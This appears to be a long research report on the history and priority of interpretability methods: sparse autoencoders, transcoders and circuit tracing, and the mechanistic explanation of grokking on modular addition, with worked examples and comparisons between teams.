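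The earlier triangle of directions, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), shows how. Suppose an SAE has learned these directions as its dictionary, its encoder uses the same three, and the constants are zero. Suppose also that its input is (−1, 1.74), which is B with strength 2.

1. The encoder scores the vector as −1 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C.
2. The ReLU turns these into coefficients of 0, 2 and 0.
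3. The decoder computes 2 × B = (−1, 1.74), which is the original vector.

Coefficients of 1, 3 and 1 would have rebuilt the vector equally well, because A, B and C add up to zero. But with $\alpha$ = 0.1, the penalty on those coefficients is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for using B alone. Training therefore favours the description with a single feature.

SAEs trained with an L1 penalty also tend to underestimate how strongly a feature is present. Lowering B's coefficient from 2 to 1.95, for example, adds only 0.0025 to the reconstruction loss but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so the best coefficient is slightly below 2.

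The encoder also makes errors when features occur together. As in the earlier example, A and B would each score 0.5 instead of 1. Classical dictionary learning avoids this by searching for the best combination of entries for every input. That is slower, and Bricken and colleagues also objected that the search might find features in the activations that the language model cannot use, because the model does no such search. An SAE's encoder is only about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

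### From the visual cortex to Toy Models

The idea of describing data with a few entries from a large dictionary goes back to research on vision. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field published a model in *Nature* of "simple cells", neurons in the brain's primary visual cortex, and followed it with a longer paper in 1997. According to *Representation Learning* (2019), a statistical review, the model's hidden vector is longer than the input, but only a few of its numbers differ noticeably from zero for any one image. The same is true of an SAE's coefficients, but an SAE computes them with a trained encoder, which Olshausen and Field did not have.

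Several groups later applied the idea to word vectors, one of them using a sparse autoencoder. In March 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to a transformer. They fitted one dictionary to the residual stream at all the layers of a 12-layer model and recovered many interpretable features. This showed, two and a half years before either of the 2023 papers, that dictionary learning finds meaningful directions inside a transformer. According to Bricken and colleagues, the dictionary had fewer entries than the stream had dimensions, so the work could not show that the model represented more features than it had dimensions.

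Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* followed in September 2022. Besides reporting experiments with very small networks, it set out three strategies for dealing with superposition: building models without it, using dictionary learning to recover the features of an ordinary model, or combining the two. Readers therefore knew which problem Anthropic considered important and which family of methods it thought might work.

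### The Conjecture report

Three months later, on 13 December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an answer on the Alignment Forum, *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They worked at Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London.

They began with artificial data, so that they would know the true directions. They drew random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and made each data point by adding up a few of them with random strengths. To make the data more like a real network's activations, they made some directions appear more often than others and some tend to appear together. Then they trained an SAE on the data alone and measured how well it had recovered the directions. For each true direction, they found the most similar direction in the learned dictionary, and they averaged those similarities.

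The SAE recovered the true directions almost completely over nearly a tenfold range of L1 penalties, and with dictionaries from one to eight times the right size. This surprised the team and a couple of other researchers they had talked to who were working on the same problem. An SAE could in principle have reached a low loss with the wrong directions. Until then, it had been reasonable to assume that resolving superposition would need a much fancier algorithm.

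The team got disappointing results when they trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a real language model, their own six-layer transformer. These looked so unlike the toy results that the team couldn't tell whether they had found the right features. They tentatively guessed that the model, whose residual stream had 256 dimensions, had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because people read too much into it, and he suspected that the SAEs hadn't trained for long enough.

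By the end of 2022 there was public evidence that an SAE works on data whose true features are known, but no good evidence that it would find anything interpretable in a language model. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge said they were publishing early so that others could start working on that question.

### Two projects in the spring and summer of 2023

Conjecture's three researchers, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, did a little more work in January and February 2023 and released slides on it on 30 April. *Minor sparse coding update* reported better results than before, though only for extremely small models.

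In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), dated 24 May, Bricken and six colleagues wrote that several months of ad hoc experiments had produced interesting but inconclusive results, and that they were now concentrating on dictionary learning and building the infrastructure to do it at scale. They had not settled on the SAE. Their worries about classical dictionary learning gave them a reason to prefer the setup that Sharkey's team had explored, but they had found SAEs more fragile and harder to tune.

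Outsiders were reproducing Conjecture's work during the same weeks. On 2 June Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith posted a replication of the toy result with public code, because Conjecture's code was proprietary. They mentioned that Bricken had also reproduced it at Anthropic. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* followed on 16 June. For it, the researchers trained their own six-layer model with a residual stream of only 32 numbers, which took about nine hours on four consumer graphics cards.

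The outside group then began publishing results that went beyond replication. On 5 July Riggs Smith reported more than 600 interpretable features in a six-layer model, though the title included the word "tentatively". One feature detected dollar signs in code for typesetting mathematics. On 17 July Cunningham posted a comparison in which the SAE's directions scored better for interpretability than the alternatives he tried. The September paper collected and extended these results.

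### The two papers compared

The papers differ in almost every practical choice.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First posted | 15 September 2023 | 4 October 2023 |
| Language models | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M (6 and 24 layers) | Two one-layer transformers trained for the study |
| Activations studied | Mainly the residual stream (512 or 1,024 numbers) | 512 MLP neurons |
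| Vectors used to train each SAE | 5–50 million | 8 billion |
| Dictionary size | Half to 8 times the vector's length | 512 to 131,072 entries (1 to 256 times) |
| Encoder and decoder | Tied (the same directions for both) | Separate |
| Main test of interpretability | Automated scores | Blinded human ratings, plus automated scores |

Cunningham and colleagues scored dictionary entries with a method that OpenAI had introduced in May 2023. GPT-4 read five fragments of text on which an entry was active and wrote an explanation of what the entry responded to. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict how active the entry would be on other fragments. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

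The scores weren't high in absolute terms. The first five entries in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the one that scored 0.55 responded to the letter W. On average, though, the scores were much higher than those for random directions, for the individual numbers in the residual stream, or for the directions found by PCA and a related method, independent component analysis (ICA). The advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 of Pythia-70M, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE barely outperformed any of the alternatives. The team suggested that features near the end of a model are best explained by their effect on its output, which GPT-4 wasn't given.

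They also tested whether the model used these directions. The model had to complete sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is Bob. The researchers ran it on a copy with Vanessa in place of Bob, recorded the SAE's coefficients, and transferred some of them into the run on the original. They then measured how close the model's predictions came to its predictions for the Vanessa sentence. They needed to change fewer directions with the SAE than with PCA to get equally close. This is better evidence than the scores because it involves altering the model's computation, but it covers one simple task and the main result comes from one layer.

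However, the SAE lost a lot of information. When the team replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty about the next token) rose from 25 to 40.

Bricken and colleagues relied more on human judgement. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation, because a neuron often looks meaningful if one reads only the texts on which it is most active. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning Jermyn couldn't even guess what it represented, while the median feature scored 12. The sample was small, with 162 features and neurons, and Jermyn had helped write the scoring rules, but the gap is very large.

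The team examined a few features in more detail, and admitted to picking easy ones. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. No single neuron does the same job. When the team fixed the feature at its highest value while the model was continuing a list of numbers, the model started producing Arabic script. An SAE trained on a second transformer, initialized with different random weights, contained a feature whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with the original's. Replacing the MLP activations with their reconstruction from a 4,096-entry dictionary preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions.

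Anthropic studied a smaller language model than Cunningham's team did. Robert Huben, one of Cunningham's co-authors, estimated that Anthropic's model had about 200,000 parameters outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, compared with 19 million for Pythia-70M. Anthropic instead used its computing power to train its SAEs on more data, at least 160 times as many activation vectors as Cunningham's team used. Cunningham's team could finish a training run in under an hour on one graphics card.

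The extra effort by Bricken's team seems to have solved a problem that Cunningham's outside team couldn't. When Cunningham's team trained SAEs on MLP layers, a large share of the dictionary entries were often "dead", meaning never active on any text. Sometimes so many were dead that there were fewer live entries than neurons. Bricken's team also had dead entries, but periodically reset them to match activation vectors that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Only 168 of their dictionary's 4,096 entries were dead at the end.

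Anthropic's paper had its own weakness because it studied a one-layer transformer, which is a very unusual language model. Bricken and colleagues responded by citing the outsiders' work, in which SAEs had also found interpretable features in models with several layers.

### Who had read what

Bricken and colleagues wrote that the outsiders, in their interim reports, had "independently investigated" SAEs in response to *Toy Models*. That sentence describes only the outsiders' work, though people have sometimes taken it to mean that neither team influenced the other. In the same paper's related-work section, Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey and his co-authors deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning, and on SAEs in particular, when Anthropic was exploring the approach as one of several.

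Anthropic's notes from May are perhaps stronger evidence, because the team wrote them before either result existed. In them, the researchers described the SAE as the setup that Sharkey's team had explored, thanked that team for helpful comments, and used its similarity measure in an experiment of their own. So four months before publication, Anthropic's researchers had read the Conjecture report closely and were in touch with Sharkey's team.

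Bricken's role is the strongest evidence against independence. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge thanked him for comments on the Conjecture report, so he knew its contents before it was public. The contributions statement in *Towards Monosemanticity* credits him with advocating for SAEs and being the first on the team to implement them. The method therefore came into the Anthropic project through someone who had seen it work in Conjecture's draft.

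That doesn't prove that Bricken got the idea there, since he had come to sparse representations by a different route. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that training a network to cope with random noise makes its activations sparse. Their co-author Olshausen had started this line of research with his model of the visual cortex. Sharkey's team cited an earlier version of the paper in an appendix and tested its method on their toy data, where it also recovered the true directions. They may have asked Bricken for comments because he already knew the subject. Influence ran in both directions, and neither side has published enough about its conversations to show which direction mattered more.

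Anthropic's team also gave technical reasons for its choice. An SAE can train on billions of examples, which they thought necessary for a model trained on a large and varied body of text, and it avoids the worry about a search that is too powerful. These reasons would have applied whether or not anyone at Conjecture had tried SAEs. But the team gave them afterwards, and researchers who had seen a simple method succeed on toy data had another reason to persist with it when it proved fragile.

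The outside team clearly built on Conjecture's work. Sharkey supervised the project and is the last author of the paper, which says that the Conjecture report motivated the work. The project's early stages were explicitly replications.

The two 2023 teams had some direct contact, though less. Cunningham and colleagues thanked Jermyn, Anthropic's blinded rater, for feedback on earlier versions of their paper. Bricken and colleagues thanked Cunningham, Ewart, Riggs Smith and Huben for comments on theirs, and compared their features with some that Riggs Smith had posted over the summer, finding matches such as a feature for German text. Each team had therefore seen some of the other's work before its own paper appeared, though by then both had been training SAEs for months.

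On 7 October, three days after Anthropic published, Huben wrote a comparison of the two papers. He thought both teams had followed the lead of the Conjecture report, though he said he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. He believed each team had been pleasantly surprised to find the other working along similar lines. Huben belonged to one of the teams and had not asked Anthropic to check his account.

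### Applying the three tests

Both teams made the same main claim, that an SAE trained on a language model's activations finds directions that are easier to interpret than its neurons. Don Patinkin's rule about central messages is easy to apply here because the claim was central to both papers. Someone who wanted evidence for it in October 2023 could have cited either one. The papers were less interchangeable for someone who wanted to train an SAE, since Cunningham's team offered code that worked on public models and Anthropic had the recipe for MLP layers. That difference soon narrowed when Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic had invited to comment before publication, replicated the core results on an open one-layer model and released his trained SAEs along with rough code.

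The outsiders' paper came out 19 days before Anthropic's. Cunningham's forum post of 17 July, which already contained the central comparison, came out 79 days before Anthropic's paper. Both intervals are short compared with the time the work took. Anthropic had been running experiments on superposition since before May, so neither paper can have prompted the other project.

The two teams were largely independent of each other. They chose different models, layers and ways of measuring success, and they had different problems with dead entries. If one team had copied the other, at least some of those choices would probably match. But neither team was independent of the Conjecture report. Cunningham's project grew out of it, and Anthropic's researchers had read it, commented on it and borrowed from it while they were still deciding on a method.

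In this report's terms, the two results are a multiple with two shared causes. *Toy Models* posed the problem and named dictionary learning as a possible answer, and the Conjecture report showed that a very simple version of dictionary learning might be enough. The agreement between the two 2023 papers is good evidence that, once both earlier works were public, someone was going to show that SAEs work on language models. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had never published the Conjecture report.

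In a later review of the post, Sharkey guessed that it had given the research programme between 0.1 and 4 months of counterfactual progress. Even four months is a modest claim from someone with every reason to rate his own contribution highly. Anthropic was already trying dictionary learning, and Bricken already knew about sparse representations, so even without the post the team would probably have tried an SAE before long. It might also have given up on SAEs sooner, though, because it found them so fragile.

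The discovery could also be dated to December 2022, with the two 2023 papers as its first successful applications. The SAE result might then be what Merton called a forestalled multiple, since Conjecture's researchers had talked to others working on the same problem. The idea of decomposing a transformer's activations could be traced further back, to academic work by Yun and his co-authors in 2021, but their paper had less effect on what followed. Cunningham's team called its approach similar to Yun's but said it was building on Sharkey's.

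### Where the method stands

Within a year the labs were training SAEs on their production models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 21 May 2024) reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, and Cunningham, by then at Anthropic, was a co-author. Other researchers developed transcoders, which adapt the idea to the computation inside an MLP layer.

Researchers raised some of the later doubts about SAEs from the start. In his review, Sharkey wrote that SAEs find directions that are easy to separate, which may not be the ones the network uses, and that they probably divide features too finely. Bricken's team had already seen features divide in larger dictionaries. Their 512-entry dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits, and their 4,096-entry dictionary had three. They thought the extra features reflected real distinctions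 in the model. If so, there may be no correct number of features, because the same model can be described more coarsely or more finely.

In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported that the usual measures of an SAE's quality come out about the same for a trained transformer as for one with random weights. Cunningham's team had compared SAEs with other methods on the same trained models, so their scores can't rule out that SAEs would do as well on a random one. Bricken's team had trained an SAE on a transformer with shuffled weights as a control. Its dictionary was full of features that responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. But that control relied on people inspecting features, and the 2025 paper suggests that automated scores can miss differences people notice. Tests that change a feature and observe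 the output are less prone to this problem.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda led, had invested heavily in SAEs, but in March 2025 it reported that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, simple linear probes did better than SAEs, including on prompts unlike those in the training data.

Defenders of SAEs replied that detecting a known property is the wrong test, because an SAE, unlike a probe, may find properties that nobody was looking for. One of the three base64 features in Anthropic's dictionary is a small example. The team saw no obvious rule for when it was active until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

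## Transcoders: a method developed by a lab and by fellowship scholars in 2024

A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates a layer of a model and shows how the layer computes the features in its output. An SAE trained on that output only lists the features. Anthropic's interpretability team described the idea of transcoders in a short note in January 2024. On 30 April, Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda posted *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, with trained transcoders, measurements and code. Dunefsky and Chlenski did the work as MATS scholars, and Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, supervised them.

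Nobody disputes that the note came first or that the scholars knew about it. The question is whether such a note counts as a discovery.

### What an SAE on the output leaves out

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 3,072 MLP neurons. An SAE finds interpretable directions, called features, in an MLP layer's output, but each feature usually draws on many neurons. To explain why a feature was active, a researcher would have to follow the non-linear functions of thousands of neurons at once.

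Researchers can avoid this by experimenting on one input at a time, changing an earlier feature and seeing whether a later one responds. In a longer paper in June, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the three researchers gave an example of what such experiments miss. An experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a later feature. It can't show whether English surnames would do the same on other sentences, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active when the later one isn't, because the neurons in between respond differently to each input.

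A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but its input is the vector $x$ that the MLP reads from the residual stream. Training minimises

$$L = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Here $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output, $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. The loss differs from an SAE's only in its target, which is the MLP's output instead of the SAE's own input. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream. Dunefsky and his co-authors compared an SAE to a debugger, which lets a programmer pause a program and read its variables, and a transcoder to a readable approximation that replaces part of the program.

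### How the link between two features splits

The stream that a later feature reads is a sum that includes the decoder vectors of all the active earlier features, each multiplied by its activation. As long as the later feature is active, its ReLU changes nothing, so its activation is its encoder vector times the stream, plus a constant. An earlier feature $i$ with decoder vector $d_i$ then contributes the following amount to a later feature $j$ with encoder vector $e_j$:

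$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the input, but the product $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on the weights, so researchers can compute it without running the model on any text.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and a later feature for surnames has the encoder vector (1, 0.5) and the constant −1. Three earlier features might feed into it:

| Earlier feature | Decoder vector | Fixed part | Contribution on "Kowalski" | Contribution on "Johnston" |
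|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish surnames | (2, 0) | 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 |
| English surnames | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 |
| Years | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Polish feature has activation 3 on "Kowalski", and the English feature has activation 2 on "Johnston". If nothing else contributes, the surname feature's activation is 6 − 1 = 5 on "Kowalski" and 3 − 1 = 2 on "Johnston". A researcher who saw only "Kowalski" could still tell from the fixed column that English surnames activate the same feature and that years have no direct effect on it.

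The fixed part is a limited guide, because a strong link matters little if the earlier feature is rarely active. For two later features, the team compared two lists: the ten earlier features with the strongest fixed links, and the ten that contributed most on real text. The lists shared six features in one case and three in the other. For the top 50, the overlap was 44% and 14%.

Attention heads can also carry information to a feature from other positions in the text. The team treated the attention weights as fixed for each input, which keeps the sums linear. The method can therefore show what information a head moved but not why it attended to those positions.

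### Who had the idea, and whom they credited

At least two groups had tried the idea before the scholars published. In *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, a forum post online by 21 December 2023, Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller listed an experiment with "MLP stretchers", sparse networks that, like transcoders, predicted an MLP's output from its input. Marks, who credited the suggestion to Max Li, thought the results seemed decent, but he and Mueller had decided not to pursue them. He asked anyone who did to get in touch.

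Anthropic's note, "Predicting Future Activations", came out the next month under the names of Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah. They had tried three variants:

- predicting the MLP's neurons after the non-linear function from their values before it
- predicting the MLP layer's final output from the residual stream before it, as a transcoder does
- predicting an attention layer's output from the stream before it

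They reported that the two MLP variants produced interpretable features, though they couldn't yet say whether these were better or worse than an ordinary SAE's. They said the main advantage was that the sparse network's weights connect directly to the stream on both sides, which makes circuits much easier to analyse. The note gave no measurements, code or examples of features. The same bulletin listed open problems that the team hoped outsiders would take up, but did not include this one.

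Dunefsky and Chlenski had their own reasons to want such a tool. Earlier in 2024, they and Nanda had tried, with Senthooran Rajamanoharan, to trace SAE features through MLP layers by approximating each layer as linear. They later cited this as a method whose results hold for only one input at a time.

In their April post, the three called transcoders an "occasionally-discussed variant" of SAEs and credited both Marks and Templeton's team. They had heard the word "transcoder" through "the MATS grapevine" and didn't know who had coined it. They claimed the trained transcoders for GPT-2 small, the comparison with SAEs, and the circuit analysis as their own contribution. The post credits Nanda with the initial idea of using transcoders to reverse-engineer features. The June paper gives Anthropic more credit. It describes transcoders as proposed but not explored in the two earlier sources, and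 thanks Batson "for a discussion that inspired us to investigate transcoders in the first place".

The two accounts are compatible if Batson told the scholars about transcoders and Nanda saw how to use them. But Batson's team had already published the idea of using transcoders for circuit analysis, so Nanda was not the first to think of it.

One reader commented under the April post that their group had been planning to train sparse MLPs like these that same week. In May, Ge and others in OpenMOSS, a Chinese academic group, published *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which combined SAEs with transcoders to make a model's computation linear for any single input. They acknowledged that their analysis might not carry over to other inputs. The June paper cites earlier work by OpenMOSS but not this paper. Both groups used the word "transcoder",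 which suggests but doesn't prove that OpenMOSS had seen the April post or heard the same talk.

### What the scholars measured

Dunefsky and colleagues expected transcoders to do worse than SAEs, because a transcoder has to learn the layer's computation as well as describe its result. They trained both on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B with a range of sparsity penalties. For each transcoder and SAE, they counted the features active on an average token, then substituted its output for the MLP's and measured how much worse the model predicted 3.2 million tokens of web text. At similar levels of sparsity, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. The comparison may be unfair to SAEs, however, because the team lacked the computing power to tune the learning rate for each method, so it tuned the rate for transcoders and used it for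 both.

In a harder test than replacing one layer, the team replaced all 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small at once for the April post. The average loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23, which means the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token fell by nearly half. Keeping the original first and last MLP layers brought the loss down to 4.06.

To compare interpretability, the researchers shuffled 50 transcoder features from one layer of Pythia-410M with 50 SAE features from the same layer. They read the texts on which each feature was most active without knowing which kind of feature it was. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to mean much. But 16 of the 38 interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features.

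They also tried to work out what a feature responds to without reading any text that activates it. For one feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they traced the links back to first-layer features and used the weights alone to find which tokens would activate those: semicolons, years, an opening parenthesis and surnames. They guessed that the feature responded to semicolons inside academic citations, and the texts that activated it confirmed this. They released the code for a case where they guessed wrong, a feature for economic statistics.

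Dunefsky's team checked their transcoders against earlier work on the greater-than circuit. In 2023 Michael Hanna and colleagues had studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, and found that MLP layer 10 plays an important part. Dunefsky's team ran all 100 prompts of that form, keeping only the layer's most variable transcoder features or only its most variable neurons. With fewer than 24 of either, the transcoder features preserved more of the model's ability. The three most variable features each responded to years in a certain range and raised the scores of later years, a much simpler explanation than one based on neurons.

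Performance dropped sharply when the researchers added the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all the years about equally. Even the complete transcoder didn't match the original layer. The largest training runs behind these results took about three and a half hours on a single graphics card, so cost can't have kept other groups from doing the same work.

### Cross-layer transcoders and Circuit Tracing

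In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* on the Transformer Circuits Thread, alongside a long study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer, but has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP and for every later one. The features of layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers $k$ together reconstruct the MLP output at layer $\ell$:

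$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell} z^{k}$$

Here $z^{k}$ lists the activations of the features at layer $k$, and the columns of $W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}$ are their decoder vectors for layer $\ell$. A model may write the same feature to the residual stream at several layers. Ordinary transcoders would count it again at each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can count it once. Anthropic now called its tool a transcoder, the name the scholars had spread, rather than "predicting future activations".

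To trace a circuit, researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and add an error term for the transcoders' mistakes on that input. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation steps fixed. Every remaining effect of one feature on another is then linear, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, and the researchers can graph these effects from the input tokens to the predicted word. The April 2024 post already had most of these steps, including the error terms, which came from work on SAE circuits by Marks and others. Anthropic's main additions were the cross-layer design and the scale. In a blog post on Anthropic's papers, Ewald (2025) puts the number of replacement neurons at up to 30 million for a model like Claude 3.5.

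Outsiders soon had versions of the tools. Hanna, who had led the greater-than study, also led the development of circuit-tracer, an open-source library. The Tübingen AI Center and others supported *CLT-Forge* (2026), another open-source library, which is for training cross-layer transcoders. Researchers who use these tools usually prune the graphs heavily. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), for example, starts from the 4,096 most influential features and keeps the smallest graph that retains 80% of the features' influence.

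Researchers still disagree about how faithful these replacement models are. A replacement model that includes error terms matches the original exactly on the chosen input by construction. Even a transcoder that always output zero would match, because the error terms would contain the whole computation. The informative test is therefore to run the model without the error terms. Ewald discusses a success rate of about 50% at predicting the next word, and defends it by pointing out how many words there are to choose from.

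Training can also lead a cross-layer transcoder to skip steps that the model takes. Suppose one layer detects something and the next layer computes a second property from it. The sparsity penalty is lower if a single early feature writes both outputs, so the resulting graph can leave out the second layer's computation.

The written explanations of features do even worse than the transcoders themselves. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) tested the explanations' accuracy by having a language model read each one and predict how active the feature would be, then using those predictions in place of the real activations. This harmed the transformer's predictions about as much as replacing the transcoder's output with zeros.

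Some researchers use the graphs without assuming that they show the true circuit. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for patterns in the graphs that distinguish correct from faulty reasoning steps, and states that it doesn't observe the underlying circuits directly. This only requires the graphs to contain some signal about errors, which is much easier to check.

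### Is a short note a discovery?

By the test of sameness, Anthropic's note and the scholars' work share a method but not a result. The second variant in the note is a transcoder, and the note contains the main argument for using one. But a reader in January 2024 couldn't have learned from it how transcoders compare with SAEs, or gotten a trained one to use. The note passes Don Patinkin's test of a central message, because transcoders are its whole subject, but it gives readers no evidence to check. It is fairer to call it a proposal. The "MLP stretchers" were an earlier proposal, but only as one item in a list of abandoned experiments.

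The note preceded the April post by 90 to 120 days, depending on which day in January it appeared, and the stretchers by at least 131 days. Those intervals are about as long as the MATS project, so the scholars could have known of the idea from the start.

The scholars acknowledge the lab's influence, which settles the third test. Merton's warning about scientists' accounts applies to denials of influence, whereas this acknowledgement reduces the scholars' own claim to originality. The two sides weren't independent, so transcoders aren't a multiple. The proposal might be one, since neither text suggests that Marks and Mueller or Templeton's team got it from the other, but neither is detailed enough to rule that out.

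If priority goes to whoever first put the idea in writing, it belongs to Max Li, who suggested it before Anthropic wrote about it. Anthropic was in turn three to four months ahead of the scholars. If priority goes to whoever first gave others a reason to believe that transcoders work, it belongs to Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda. The second rule suits this case better, because Marks and Mueller had the idea and dropped it, which they would have been less likely to do if its value had been clear from the idea alone.

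## Grokking on modular addition: an explanation found outside the labs

In the transcoder case, outsiders showed that a method proposed by a lab worked, whereas the grokking work began with a lab's unexplained observation. Researchers at OpenAI noticed that a small network could fit its training data, keep failing on nearly all unseen questions for a very long time, and then quite suddenly start getting them right. On 15 August 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, neither of whom worked for a lab, published an account of what one such network had learned, including the formula.

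OpenAI and the two outsiders did not make the same discovery, since OpenAI found grokking and the outsiders explained it. The explanation is the better place to look for parallel work, because several other groups, some at companies, were studying the same puzzle at around the same time.

### What OpenAI reported

Modular arithmetic wraps around like a clock. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 90 + 10 is 3. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of such operations. Each number was a separate symbol, so the inputs did not show that 5 comes after 4. On division modulo 97, with half the table as training data, the network got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become near perfect.

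The team also found that weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes they tried. When they plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle.

They posted the paper in January 2022, the date people usually give, but an ICLR workshop, *The Role of Mathematical Reasoning in General Artificial Intelligence*, had accepted an earlier version. The workshop took place on 7 May 2021, 15 months before Nanda and Lieberum published their answer to the puzzle.

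### Adding with angles

Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, studied a transformer with a single layer that adds two numbers modulo 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them, about 3,830. Given $a$ and $b$, it outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The account they reached, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) set out more formally in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, has four steps:

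1. The embedding turns $a$ into an angle $wa$, stored as $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$. The frequency $w$ is $2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the angles, using the identities $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and $\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$.
3. The output weights give each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113.
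4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

The wrapping around comes free, because a full turn of the circle brings an angle back to where it started.

Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With $k = 1$, each step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°. The number 3 sits at 154.3° and 6 at 308.6°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is the same as 102.9°, the position of 2. The scores are:

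| Candidate $c$ | Score with $k=1$ | Score with $k=2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores about 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers, 1 and 3. With two, the margin is about 1.6, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. For a modulus of 113, a single frequency gives a margin of only about 0.0015. The network used five, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and if all five counted equally, the margin would be about 2.4.

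The first and third steps are easy for a network. It has one embedding vector for each number, so it can store any function of that number, including a cosine, as a lookup table. The third step only needs weighted sums. The hard part is the multiplication in the second step, since a network mostly adds. Attention can multiply, because it multiplies a weight by a value, and both can depend on the input. The ReLU can do it roughly too, which surprised Nanda. He gave the approximation

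$$\text{ReLU}(0.5 + \cos kx + \cos ky) \approx 0.71 + 0.695\cos kx + 0.695\cos ky + 0.43\cos kx \cos ky$$

The last term is the product the network needs. Other neurons produce other combinations, and the output weights add them up so that the unwanted terms cancel.

### Evidence that the network adds this way

Every correct method of addition gives the same answers, so we can't tell from a formula's correct answers alone whether a network uses it. Nanda and colleagues therefore looked for traces of the formula in the weights and then tried removing parts of it.

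The embedding consisted almost entirely of waves at six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network used five of those six. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, approximated the matrix that maps neurons to output scores to within 0.55% of its norm. Along those directions, $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. Of the 512 neurons, 433 were well approximated by simple combinations of waves at a single frequency.

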